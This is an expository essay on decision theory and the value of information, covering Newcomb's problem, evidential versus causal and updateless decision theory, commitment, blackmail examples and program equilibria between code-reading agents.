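| Reliability of the report | First round | Fifth round |
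|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

At first, the 90% reports seemed to discourage leaders from committing, but this effect faded with experience. In an extra session with 90% reports and ten rounds, the number of leaders who committed rose from 3 of 11 in the first round to 9 of 11 in each of the last three. (Huck and Müller suspect that leaders with perfect reports became bored and started trying something different.)

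The leaders kept their advantage because followers mostly trusted the reports. In the games with unreliable reports, followers who received a report that the leader had committed ignored it in only 16 of 212 cases. A follower in Bagwell's equilibrium would have ignored it every time.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that real followers have good reason to observe the leader's choice, because they can never be completely certain of a leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality. In the example of the two firms, a follower that expects the large amount should pay the fee of 0.1 if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the leader has produced the normal amount. Morgan and Vardy similarly find that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational.

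## Should an agent look when a predictor has already modelled it?

The answer depends on whether the agent, when calculating expected value, should treat its own choices as evidence about what the predictor has done. A predictor forecasts another agent's choice and acts on the forecast before that agent chooses. By the time the agent decides whether to look, the predictor has already acted, so looking can't provoke a response as it did in the guessing game, and Good's theorem may apply again.

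### A free look into the box

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

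Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in print in 1969, and Neal (2026) observes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

The two main positions correspond to two ways of calculating expected value. Let K stand for a possible state of everything the agent's choice cannot influence, which here means whether the million is in the box. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an act *a* by

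V(a) = Σ P(K | a) · u(a, K),

where P(K | a) is the probability of K given that the agent does *a*. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks it by

U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(a, K),

which uses the same probability of K for every act.

An EDT agent takes only the opaque box because it expects $990,000 from doing so (99% of a million), but $11,000 from taking both (1% of a million, plus $1,000). A CDT agent takes both because it reasons that the million is either there or not, and that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either case.

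Suppose the agent can look into the opaque box for free before choosing. Skyrms adds the condition that the predictor is just as accurate about people who receive this offer. If the agent sees the million, taking both boxes gives it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it sees an empty box, taking both gives it $1,000 instead of nothing. So even an EDT agent will take both boxes after looking, and it can work this out in advance. Since agents who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty, it expects only $11,000 if it looks.

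| Policy | What an EDT agent expects |
|---|---|
| Don't look, take only the opaque box | $990,000 |
| Don't look, take both boxes | $11,000 |
| Look, then take both boxes | $11,000 |
| Look, then take only the opaque box whatever it holds | $990,000 |

The agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid the free look. The last policy in the table would save it this money, but an agent that applies EDT again after looking will not follow that policy unless it binds itself beforehand to taking one box. An updateless agent would follow the policy without binding itself.

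If the predictor is right with probability R, looking costs an EDT agent

(2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

which is positive once R is above 50.05%. A predictor that is right 60% of the time makes the look worth −$199,000. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, gives the figure for a predictor that is right 90% of the time, which is −$799,000.

Predictors of modest accuracy are plausible. Everitt and colleagues mention employers who judge whether a worker is trustworthy, and add that someone predicting an AI may have its source code. Neal argues that ordinary statistical patterns in human behaviour are enough to make EDT and CDT disagree, and that taking both boxes is then the rational choice. Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, someone facing the boxes cannot tell whether they are the real person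 or the simulated one. Even CDT then recommends taking one box, because if they are the simulated person, that choice causes the predictor to fill the real box.

In the ordinary version of the problem, looking is worth nothing to a CDT agent, because it takes both boxes either way. If it assigns probability q to the million being there, it expects q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 whether or not it looks. An agent that knows it will take both boxes should set q at about 1%, so it expects the same $11,000 as an EDT agent that looks.

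### Where Good's proof breaks down

Good's proof assumes that the probabilities of the states of the world don't depend on what the agent does. Skyrms points out that in EDT they do. Before looking, an EDT agent gives the million a 99% chance if it takes one box and a 1% chance if it takes both. After looking, it knows what the box holds, so its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, and it loses the reason it had to take one box.

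CDT meets the condition, and Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds for the most general form of CDT under two assumptions. The first is that the result of the observation does not change how much the agent values each outcome. The second is that the result gives the agent information only about the state of the world, and does not change the chance that an act leads to a given outcome in that state.

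The same difference affects how much an agent should think before it acts. Some defenders of EDT argue that an agent who has almost decided can take its own inclination into account. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes Ellery Eells's version of this argument, known as the tickle defence. Suppose the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice both stem from the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent can sense these before it acts. Once it has taken them into account, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box. It then takes both boxes, and the free look is worth zero to it, as it is to a CDT agent. Isaacs and Levinstein think it unclear whether the defence works in Newcomb's problem. Skyrms raises the further difficulty that an EDT agent may prefer not to take its inclination into account, for the same reason that it prefers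 not to look.

A CDT agent normally has no reason to avoid information that comes from its own thinking, but Skyrms gives an exception. A demon predicts which of two boxes the agent will choose and puts money in the other, $1,000 if that is box A and $1,100 if it is box B. Whenever the agent leans towards one box, the other looks better, so the agent might never decide. If failing to decide would leave it with nothing, it may do better by choosing at once. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agent will still make a choice after learning more.

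### When a CDT agent refuses to look

*Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (Maher, 1990) shows that a CDT agent can also have a reason to refuse a free observation when the decision to look is itself evidence about something the agent cares about. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, 2023) gives a simplified version of Maher's example.

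A psychologist named Finkelstein has put one coin in a black box and another in a white box. The agent can bet that the coin in the black box is heads up, winning 50 cents if it is and losing $1 if it isn't. It may look in the white box first, and Finkelstein has already predicted whether it will.

Suppose the predictor placed the coin in the black box heads up if he expected the agent to look and tails up if he did not. His predictions are right nine times in ten. The coin in the white box is unrelated. The agent thinks it is as likely to look as not, so it initially gives the black-box coin a 50% chance of being heads.

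If the agent looks, it will treat the fact that it looked as evidence and put the chance of heads at 90%. The bet will then seem to be worth 35 cents on average, so the agent will take it. But a CDT agent deciding whether to look still puts the chance at 50%, because looking in one box cannot turn over a coin in another. At 50%, the bet it would make after looking loses 25 cents on average. If it doesn't look, it won't bet and will lose nothing, so it refuses to look.

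An EDT agent would accept, because looking is evidence of a favourable coin result. The two theories' answers are the reverse of those they give for the free look in Newcomb's problem.

The CDT agent avoids looking because it expects to make its later choice using a probability it does not yet accept. If it could settle that choice now, it could look and then not bet, which would be no worse than not looking. Maher proves more generally that CDT never recommends against a free observation if the agent controls its later choices.

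Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proposes changing the theory instead, by adding a rule that forbids an option if, supposing the agent had chosen it, another would look better. If the agent looks, the coin is probably heads up and the bet is a good one, so the agent has no reason to wish it had not looked. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that, under certain assumptions, free observations always pass this test, so the amended theory never forbids them. In some other problems, however, every option fails the test, so the agent has no permitted choice.

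### The hitchhiker who knows it is safe

In both of these cases, the predictor made its prediction before the agent decided whether to look. A CDT agent can gain much more from ignorance if it can arrange to be ignorant before the prediction. A case based on one by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why.

A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert without money. A driver who is good at reading people will take the hitchhiker to town, but only if he expects the hitchhiker to pay him $1,000 on arrival. Suppose rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker and the driver is right 99% of the time. A hitchhiker who would pay in town can expect $989,010 (99% of $999,000), and one who would not can expect $10,000 (1% of $1,000,000).

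Once in town, the hitchhiker knows it is safe. Paying would cost $1,000 and could not affect the rescue, so a CDT agent would keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves the agent in the desert. An EDT agent would also refuse to pay and so be left behind, because once it knows it has been rescued, refusing is no longer evidence that the driver left it in the desert.

The agent would be better off if it could not tell when it was safe. Suppose that on one trip in ten the driver asks for the money still in the desert, and makes any passenger who refuses get out. An agent that can see where it is will pay in the desert and refuse in town. Refusing would save a blindfolded agent $1,000 but carry a one-in-ten risk of losing $1,000,000, so it pays whenever the driver asks.

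If the driver can see the blindfold before he decides whether to stop, a CDT agent should put it on, because this causes the driver to take the agent. Its expected payoff rises from about $10,000 to $989,010. A promise to pay would not help, but a binding arrangement to pay on arrival would work just as well as the blindfold.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would not benefit from blindfolding itself, even before the prediction, because it takes both boxes even without seeing what is inside. To benefit, it would have to commit itself to taking only one box.

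### Does evidential decision theory bury its head in the sand?

The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". He was writing about Newcomb's problem, but an agent that pays $979,000 to avoid a free look might seem even more like an ostrich.

However, neither Wells nor Isaacs and Levinstein base their case against EDT on the free look. Isaacs and Levinstein note that the agent pays to stop itself from making a choice it already considers bad, so it gets something for its money. They also point out that one can recommend taking one box without treating the choice as good news. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares develop a theory that does this. An agent using it considers what would happen if its decision procedure produced a different output, and counts the predictor's model of that procedure among the things that would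 change.

Wells adds that agents who pay to avoid the look end up richer, on average, than CDT agents who accept it. Defenders of EDT often use such comparisons to argue for taking one box. Wells replies that the comparison is unfair because the predictor in Newcomb's problem gives some agents a better opportunity than others before they choose. Wells compares this to someone putting a million dollars in the opaque box for every blue-eyed person. A blue-eyed person who left the other $1,000 behind would get rich despite choosing badly.

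Wells therefore constructs a case in which everyone has the same opportunity. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying has no advantage.

A predictor has forecast whether the agent will pay for the box. If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take the box for free, the predictor turns a light on. If the box contains the bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay, it turns the light off. Otherwise, it tosses a coin to decide whether the light is on or off. The agent can look at the light for free or spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

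The table shows what an EDT agent expects at the second step if the predictor is always right. It leaves out the $2,000 fee.

| What the agent has seen | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Nothing | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If the light is on, paying for the box is evidence that the predictor expected the agent to pay, and then the light could be on only if the box held the cheque. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill. An EDT agent therefore pays if the light is on, and similar reasoning leads it to pay if the light is off. But before it looks, it would prefer to take the box for free, so it spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free either way, and gains $1,000 on average.

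One defence of EDT is that its agents lose money here only if they cannot bind themselves to a plan. Wells answers that CDT agents in the same position can't bind themselves either, but still make a profit.

Ahmed argues in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells has not found a decision problem in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents facing the same problem. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) explains the objection this way: the two agents start with different beliefs, because one expects to pay for the box after looking and the other does not. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this criticism. Weatherson replies that EDT and CDT agents also hold different beliefs about the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. If that makes a comparison unfair, defenders of EDT cannot cite the wealth of agents who take one box as support for their theory.

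In an earlier paper, *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) attacks the idea of unequal opportunity that Wells uses to defend CDT. Ahmed argues that philosophers who accept the usual account of Frankfurt cases cannot consistently say that people who took both boxes never had a chance at the million. Frankfurt cases are thought experiments about free will in which an agent supposedly lacks the opportunity to do otherwise.

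Weatherson offers another case, in which the agents begin with the same beliefs. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "up" or "down". A predictor who has already forecast the agent's policy hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The table gives the agent's payoffs.

| Coin and announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
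| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, every agent says "up". If it lands tails, an EDT agent treats its own announcement as evidence about what the predictor expected. Saying "up" suggests that the predictor expected "up" in either case and will have to guess at random, which is worth 34 on average. Saying "down" suggests that the predictor expected "down" after tails and will correctly guess tails, which is worth 44. The agent says "down", so its announcements always reveal the coin, and it averages 42 over the whole game. Some versions of CDT recommend saying "up" whichever way the coin lands, and an agent that does so reveals nothing and averages 127.

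An EDT agent that could not see the coin would also say "up" and get 127, so it should be willing to give up as much as 85 to avoid seeing the coin. (Weatherson gives the 42 and the 127, but does not consider an agent that cannot see the coin.) The loss has the same source as in the guessing game, where knowledge led the defender to a policy that its opponent had anticipated. Weatherson does not conclude that EDT is wrong, since the EDT agent would do better than its rival if the payoff of 400 were below 60. He argues that neither side can settle the dispute by asking who ends up richer.

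In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI that loses money because of a message it receives. The AI trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI sends a message demanding $100 million exactly when either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The message explains all this. An EDT agent that receives it will pay, since refusing would mean there is a scandal.

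With a perfect predictor, an AI that pays loses an average of $100.2 million, while one that visibly blocks all messages loses an average of $0.6 million from the scandal. Being able to read the message therefore costs an EDT agent $99.6 million on average. A CDT agent can read the message safely because it will not pay.

Isaacs and Levinstein's own example does not depend on an outside predictor or any later decision. A prisoner's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. They show him a light twice. It is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if heads, and otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. They erase his memory after each showing, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

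If the prisoner doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does, he may be on the second occasion and seeing red only because he paid on the first, so the light is weaker evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that the chance drops to about 86.7% in a version where one light is bright and the other dim, in random order. An EDT agent would therefore pay, even though paying doesn't reduce how often prisoners are tortured. It only makes the red light less informative by making them see it more often.

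This is a stronger objection than the free look because the prisoner has no later choice to protect. It does not show that EDT agents will deceive themselves in any way they can. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed that EDT does not recommend taking a pill that makes one believe all is well. They also accept that the verdict would probably change if an agent had to stand by its choice on the supposition that it had made it, but they doubt that this requirement is justified.

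### When an EDT agent will pay to learn

EDT agents value some information about agents that may have predicted them. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is equally likely to be 99% accurate or to fill the opaque box at random. An agent that finds out which kind of predictor it faces can take one box if the predictor is accurate and both if it is random. Finding out is worth $500 to an EDT agent, because half the time it lets the agent take an extra $1,000 without reducing the expected amount in the opaque box.

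In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden studies a similar question about agents that reason alike. If Alice and Bob follow similar procedures, Alice's decision to cooperate is evidence that Bob will cooperate too. Finnveden defines Alice's "acausal influence" on Bob as how much more likely Bob is to do something if Alice does the corresponding thing. Finnveden assumes that nobody predicts or observes anyone else's choice.

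In the simplest example, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Suppose each one's influence on the other is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. Sending the money is worth 50 cents if the influence is 0.5 (half of $3, minus $1) and −70 cents if it is 0.1, so without further information neither sends it. If both can find out which it is, they will send the money only when it is 0.5, which is worth 25 cents on average. An EDT agent will therefore pay up to 25 cents to learn how closely its choices correlate with the other's.

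The result is less obvious if influence runs in one direction. Suppose Alice may influence Bob, Bob may influence Carol, and Carol may influence Alice. In each pair, the influence is equally likely to be complete or absent. Each person can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Each should send money to the person who may influence them, so Alice should send it to Carol. Her choice is then evidence that Bob will send money to her.

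For 10 cents, each person can check whether one of these influences exists.

| Alice's plan | Average cost of sending | Average amount received | Average gain after any fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send money to Carol without checking | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send it only if Alice influences Bob | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send it only if Carol influences Alice | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice should check whether Carol influences her, even though her only reason to send anything is her own influence on Bob. If she checked her influence on Bob, Bob's corresponding plan would be to send her money only if he influences Carol, which is of no use to Alice. If she checks whether Carol influences her, Bob's corresponding plan is to check whether Alice influences him, so he sends the money exactly when her choice made a difference to his. Finnveden finds this conclusion puzzling, but thinks it probably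 extends to larger groups.

Some information would still destroy the reason to cooperate. If Alice estimated Carol's influence on her after taking her own decision into account, she would always get zero, just as an agent's choice is no evidence about the contents of a box it has already seen. Finnveden also warns against learning too much about one's bargaining position. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, and both would benefit from an agreement that whoever gains it will help the other. If Alice learns before committing that she is the one with power, she may no longer have a reason to help Bob. An EDT agent in her position can therefore do better by committing before it finds out.

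## Does choosing a policy in advance remove the reason to stay ignorant?

Choosing a policy in advance removes the reason to stay ignorant if other agents respond to the policy itself, but not if they can see only that the agent looked. Unlike an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT), an updateless agent has no reason to avoid a free look into Newcomb's box. Seeing the contents changes its action only if the policy it chose beforehand makes the action depend on them.

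### How an updateless agent chooses

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein explain that it combines two ideas. One is to choose a whole policy instead of a single action. The agent considers every function from observations to actions, works out how well it could expect to do with each, and picks the best. Only then does it check what it has observed and take the action its policy prescribes. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, write the expected payoff of a policy π as

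U(π) = Σₒ p(π → o) · u(o),

where u(o) is the payoff of an outcome *o* and p(π → o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent follows π. These probabilities come from the agent's prior, meaning its beliefs before it observed anything.

Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help a lone agent, but it can help when a predictor is present, because what the agent would do after an observation can affect how likely it is to make that observation.

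Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with blackmail. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and a wealthy AI $150 million each unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher can predict the AI perfectly, and releases the virus only if the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, paying saves the AI $50 million, so an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) pays, and the researcher, foreseeing this, releases the virus. An updateless agent compares the two policies from the start. It chooses to refuse, because the researcher never releases the virus against an agent that will refuse, and so it loses nothing instead of $100 million. The CDT agent could protect itself by visibly making sure that no demand could reach it, as Schelling suggested. The updateless agent is protected by its policy of refusing, so it can read all its messages.

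The other idea concerns what the agent treats as depending on its choice. Suppose the researcher makes the prediction from an old copy of the AI's program. A version of CDT that chooses whole policies would still pay, because nothing the AI does now can causally affect the old copy. An updateless agent reasons that it and the copy run the same procedure, so if one refuses, the other does too.

Functional decision theory, which compares the outputs of the agent's decision procedure, also rests on this idea. *Functional Decision Theory* compares the agent and the predictor to two calculators that show the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. The theory does not treat every correlation this way. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Under EDT, the agent should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the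 lesion. An agent using functional decision theory smokes if it enjoys smoking, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning.

Both theories need an account of what would happen if a procedure gave an output that it does not actually give. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had a satisfactory account.

### A look that costs nothing

Suppose an updateless agent looks into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, and its policy is to take only that box whatever it sees. In 99% of cases, it sees the million and takes it, leaving the other $1,000. In the remaining 1%, it sees an empty box, still leaves the $1,000, and gets nothing. It averages $990,000, the same as it would get without looking.

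The free look, which an EDT agent would pay $979,000 to avoid, is therefore worth zero to an updateless agent. In other cases, information has positive value. In the guessing game, learning the state is worth nearly 0.5 to an updateless defender whose policy the attacker can read, because it will guess slightly less than half the time.

The reasoning behind Good's theorem applies again here. If others respond only to what the agent will do, the agent can adopt a policy of ignoring the observation and earn exactly what it would have earned without looking, so looking cannot lower its expected payoff. *Functional Decision Theory* accordingly claims that agents using the theory "assign non-negative value to information".

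To keep this guarantee, the agent must sometimes act against its own interests as they stand after it has looked. An agent that sees an empty box, for example, must leave behind $1,000 it could have taken. The sacrifice is harder to accept in counterfactual mugging, where a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, but after heads the agent knows it will get nothing in return for its $100.

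*Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that the gain in this case goes to another possible self, which the agent rules out once it sees heads. Whether paying is a good policy therefore depends entirely on the probabilities the agent started with.

### Yudkowsky's claim and Soto's reply

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information. Such an agent responds to news as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. The one exception Yudkowsky allows is that a perverse agent, meaning one that loses by doing so, might punish it for having learned something.

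Martín Soto, who has researched updateless reasoning, agrees that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but argues that it still has to choose how much its actions should depend on what it learns. In the game of Chicken, a driver that responds to the other's move can be forced to swerve, but ignoring that move risks a crash. Neither policy is better against every kind of driver, so the agent has to rely on its prior, which may be wrong.

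An example from Macé and colleagues shows how much the best policy can depend on the prior. Alice is driving towards a predictor that moves first, and she sees its move before choosing her own. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she goes straight, −1 if she gives way, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor swerves if it foresees that she will go straight whatever it does, and otherwise goes straight. A crazy predictor always goes straight. If *c* is the probability that the predictor is crazy, always going straight has an expected payoff of −10*c*, while giving way to a predictor that goes straight has an expected payoff of −1. Alice should therefore always go straight if *c* is below one in ten.

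If Alice believes that c is 5%, she will always go straight and expect to lose 0.5. If half of all predictors are in fact crazy, she will lose 5 on average, when she could have lost 1. Two updateless agents can also crash into each other, because each will go straight if it is confident that the other will give way. Soto knows of no convincing argument that highly intelligent agents would start with beliefs, or ideas of fairness, that prevent this.

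Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which information to use. That decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned, so others could exploit it as before. If it didn't, the agent would be relying on its prior again. In a comment on a post by abramdemski (2017), *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Soto adds that an agent could avoid the problem only if it already knew what to take into account. It would need either a lucky prior or a great deal of thought, and thinking is itself a way of learning.

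The two positions are largely compatible. Yudkowsky's claim is about what the agent expects under its own prior, and Soto does not show that such an agent would ever expect to gain by avoiding evidence. But an agent with a bad prior can observe all the evidence and still act as though it hadn't.

### When the agent thinks of something new

A prior can also leave out a possibility altogether. Macé and colleagues call an updateless agent *closed-minded* if it keeps to its plan when it becomes aware of something it had never considered. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that would have been best under that prior. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent starts again with a longer list of possibilities, without treating what it has seen as evidence for or against any of them.

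Suppose Alice has never considered that a predictor might be crazy. She plans always to go straight and is sure the predictor will swerve. Instead it goes straight, and it occurs to her that the predictor might be crazy. If she decides she should have given this a probability of one half from the start, always going straight would have been worth −5, so she swerves.

| Alice's approach | Payoff against an ordinary predictor | Payoff against a crazy predictor |
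|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −1 |

Being open-minded protects Alice from the crash but lets the ordinary predictor exploit her. The predictor goes straight because it foresees that this will make her think of crazy predictors and give way. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They also consider an agent that revises its plan only when this would not leave it open to exploitation. In this example, that agent would have to keep going straight, even against a crazy predictor. They prefer the agent that is sometimes exploited.

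This only partly answers Soto. It helps an agent whose prior left something out, but leaves open what the new prior should be. It also restores some of the reason to stay ignorant, because an open-minded Alice would do better against an ordinary predictor if the predictor knew that nothing could make her think of crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues accept that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded, for example because a fixed policy would be easier for other agents to simulate and so a more effective commitment.

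### An observer who cannot read the policy

Yudkowsky's exception for perverse agents is too narrow if an observer can see that an agent looked but cannot read its policy. Such an observer may gain by avoiding agents that look, in which case it is not perverse by Yudkowsky's definition. The one-shot envelope game is an example, although it comes from work that was not about updateless agents.

In that game, a partner decides whether to trust an agent after seeing whether it checked how tempting it would be to defect. With the payoffs used earlier and an 80% chance of low temptation, the partner gets 1 by trusting an agent that always cooperates, but loses 1 on average by trusting one that looks and then defects when the temptation is high. Suppose one in ten of the agents that look would cooperate whatever they found, and the partner can't tell which. The partner would lose 0.8 on average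 by trusting every agent that looks, so it does better to leave whenever an agent looks. An agent that would have cooperated anyway then gets 0 if it looks and 2 if it doesn't. The free information is therefore worth −2 to that agent, without the partner giving up any payoff to punish it.

The partner would have reason to be wary even if it knew the agent was updateless. Always cooperating is a good policy only if it makes others more willing to trust the agent. If the partner's decision depends on whether the agent looked, and not on the agent's policy, then an updateless agent that looks does best by defecting when the temptation is high, like any other agent.

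If the partner can read the policy, the agent has a reason to learn how high the temptation is. It could commit to cooperating when the temptation is low and defecting slightly less than half the time when it is high. The partner would still gain a little by staying, and the agent's average payoff would be almost 2.2.

The best reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is that the agent loses because of what others infer when they see it look in the envelope, not because of what it learns. Looking in secret would do it no harm, and nobody claims that information is worth having however much harm comes from being seen to get it. An updateless agent can also take this harm into account when it chooses its policy, and make leaving the envelope sealed part of that policy. It then does as well as it can, and never has to protect itself from its own later choices.

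This reply successfully defends the theory's account of how an agent should handle what it knows. But under this reply, an updateless agent can still have a good reason to stay ignorant when everyone around it behaves sensibly. That reason disappears only if the agent can show others its policy, and choosing a policy in advance does not by itself make it visible to them.

### Facts an agent learns by thinking

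An agent can also learn too much by reasoning. In a version of Newcomb's problem called *agent simulates predictor*, the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The predictor cannot run the agent's program in full, so it forecasts the agent's choice from a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. The agent can simulate the predictor and work out the forecast.

Once the agent knows the forecast, it treats the contents of the opaque box as settled and takes both boxes, since that is worth $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker reasoner that could not work out the forecast would treat the forecast as depending on its own decision, take one box and get $1,000,000.

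The stronger agent's mistake resembles the EDT agent's, except that the stronger agent learns what is in the box by calculation. An agent that is updateless only about observations can still make this mistake, because it may work out the forecast while choosing its policy.

abramdemski suggests that the agent should choose its policy after only a little thinking. The proposal uses a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs it briefly and uses the rough results to choose a policy, which specifies how to use the better results that will come later. For example, an agent that is going to think for *n* steps could choose its policy after log(n) steps. If it plans to think for a million steps and uses logarithms to base 2, it will choose after about 20.

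If the agent chooses a policy early enough, the predictor can reproduce the choice, and the agent does not yet know the forecast. The agent can therefore see that a policy of taking one box will lead the predictor to fill that box. It can then calculate the forecast without harm, because it has already decided what to do.

It is hard to know when the agent should choose its policy. If it chooses too early, it relies on beliefs that may be absurd, but if it waits too long, it may already have worked out the forecast. abramdemski calls the method "a dirty trick" and offers no principled way to set the time. In the comments, Richard Ngo asks whether the agent could add another stage, using even earlier beliefs to decide how to use the early ones. Soto answers that extra stages protect better against learning too much, but also give more influence to the earliest and least sensible beliefs.

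An example in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* shows why it is hard to decide how much an agent should know when it chooses a policy. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, the predictor replaces the coin toss with the question of whether some large number is prime. The agent should know enough mathematics to understand the offer, but not enough to answer the question. Between those two levels of knowledge, it could run many quick tests, such as checking whether the number is even, and each might change the odds. One commenter adds that an agent too weak to answer the question is also too weak to prove that the question is hard, so it cannot rule out that the answer is a few steps away. The reply is that the agent could still judge from experience that such questions are usually hard.

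Another proposal avoids the timing problem by making the agent updateless about what it observes but not about what it computes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. This would remove one of the pressures behind commitment races, in which agents may stop thinking to avoid discovering what others have committed to. The agent could still take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and refuse to pay the blackmailer.

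One objection is that the line between observing and computing is unclear. An agent could work out whether a number is prime or read the answer off another machine's screen, and it is hard to see why it should use the fact in one case but not the other. Defenders reply that one can draw the line for any particular agent by specifying its sensors and counting everything that happens inside the agent as computation.

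A more serious objection is that other agents may not follow the same rule. If an agent always acts on what it works out, a rival can commit to something harsh and rely on the agent to deduce this and give way. The agent would also take both boxes in *agent simulates predictor*. It could prevent this by committing to take only one box before it calculated the forecast, but it would have to recognise the danger in time and commit before thinking much about it. Supporters of the proposal accept these losses because they expect such cases to be rare.

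*Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests treating the cases differently according to who benefits. In *agent simulates predictor*, ignoring the forecast makes the agent itself richer, so it does not have to sacrifice anything for a possible self it knows does not exist. Agents might therefore have firm guarantees in such cases and settle for weaker ones in counterfactual mugging. The discussion does not give a way to build this into a logical inductor.

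## What changes when agents can read each other's code?

When agents can read each other's code, each can make its behaviour depend on what the other's program will do, so agents that would otherwise betray each other can cooperate. Readable code can also remove an agent's reason to stay ignorant, because the agent can learn whatever it likes while others can see from its code how it will use the information. Both benefits depend on how the other agents' programs respond.

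### Cooperating with an exact copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. The first player's payoff comes first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. An ordinary commitment doesn't help, because if one player visibly binds itself to cooperate, the other still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the general point that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game. A player needs a commitment that depends on what the other player has committed to.

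Players can visibly commit to a strategy by submitting programs to play for them. Each program receives the other program's code as input and then cooperates or defects. The players cannot change their programs after submitting them, so the code is binding as well as readable. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004.

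Tennenholtz's example, now known as CliqueBot, compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two copies are a program equilibrium.

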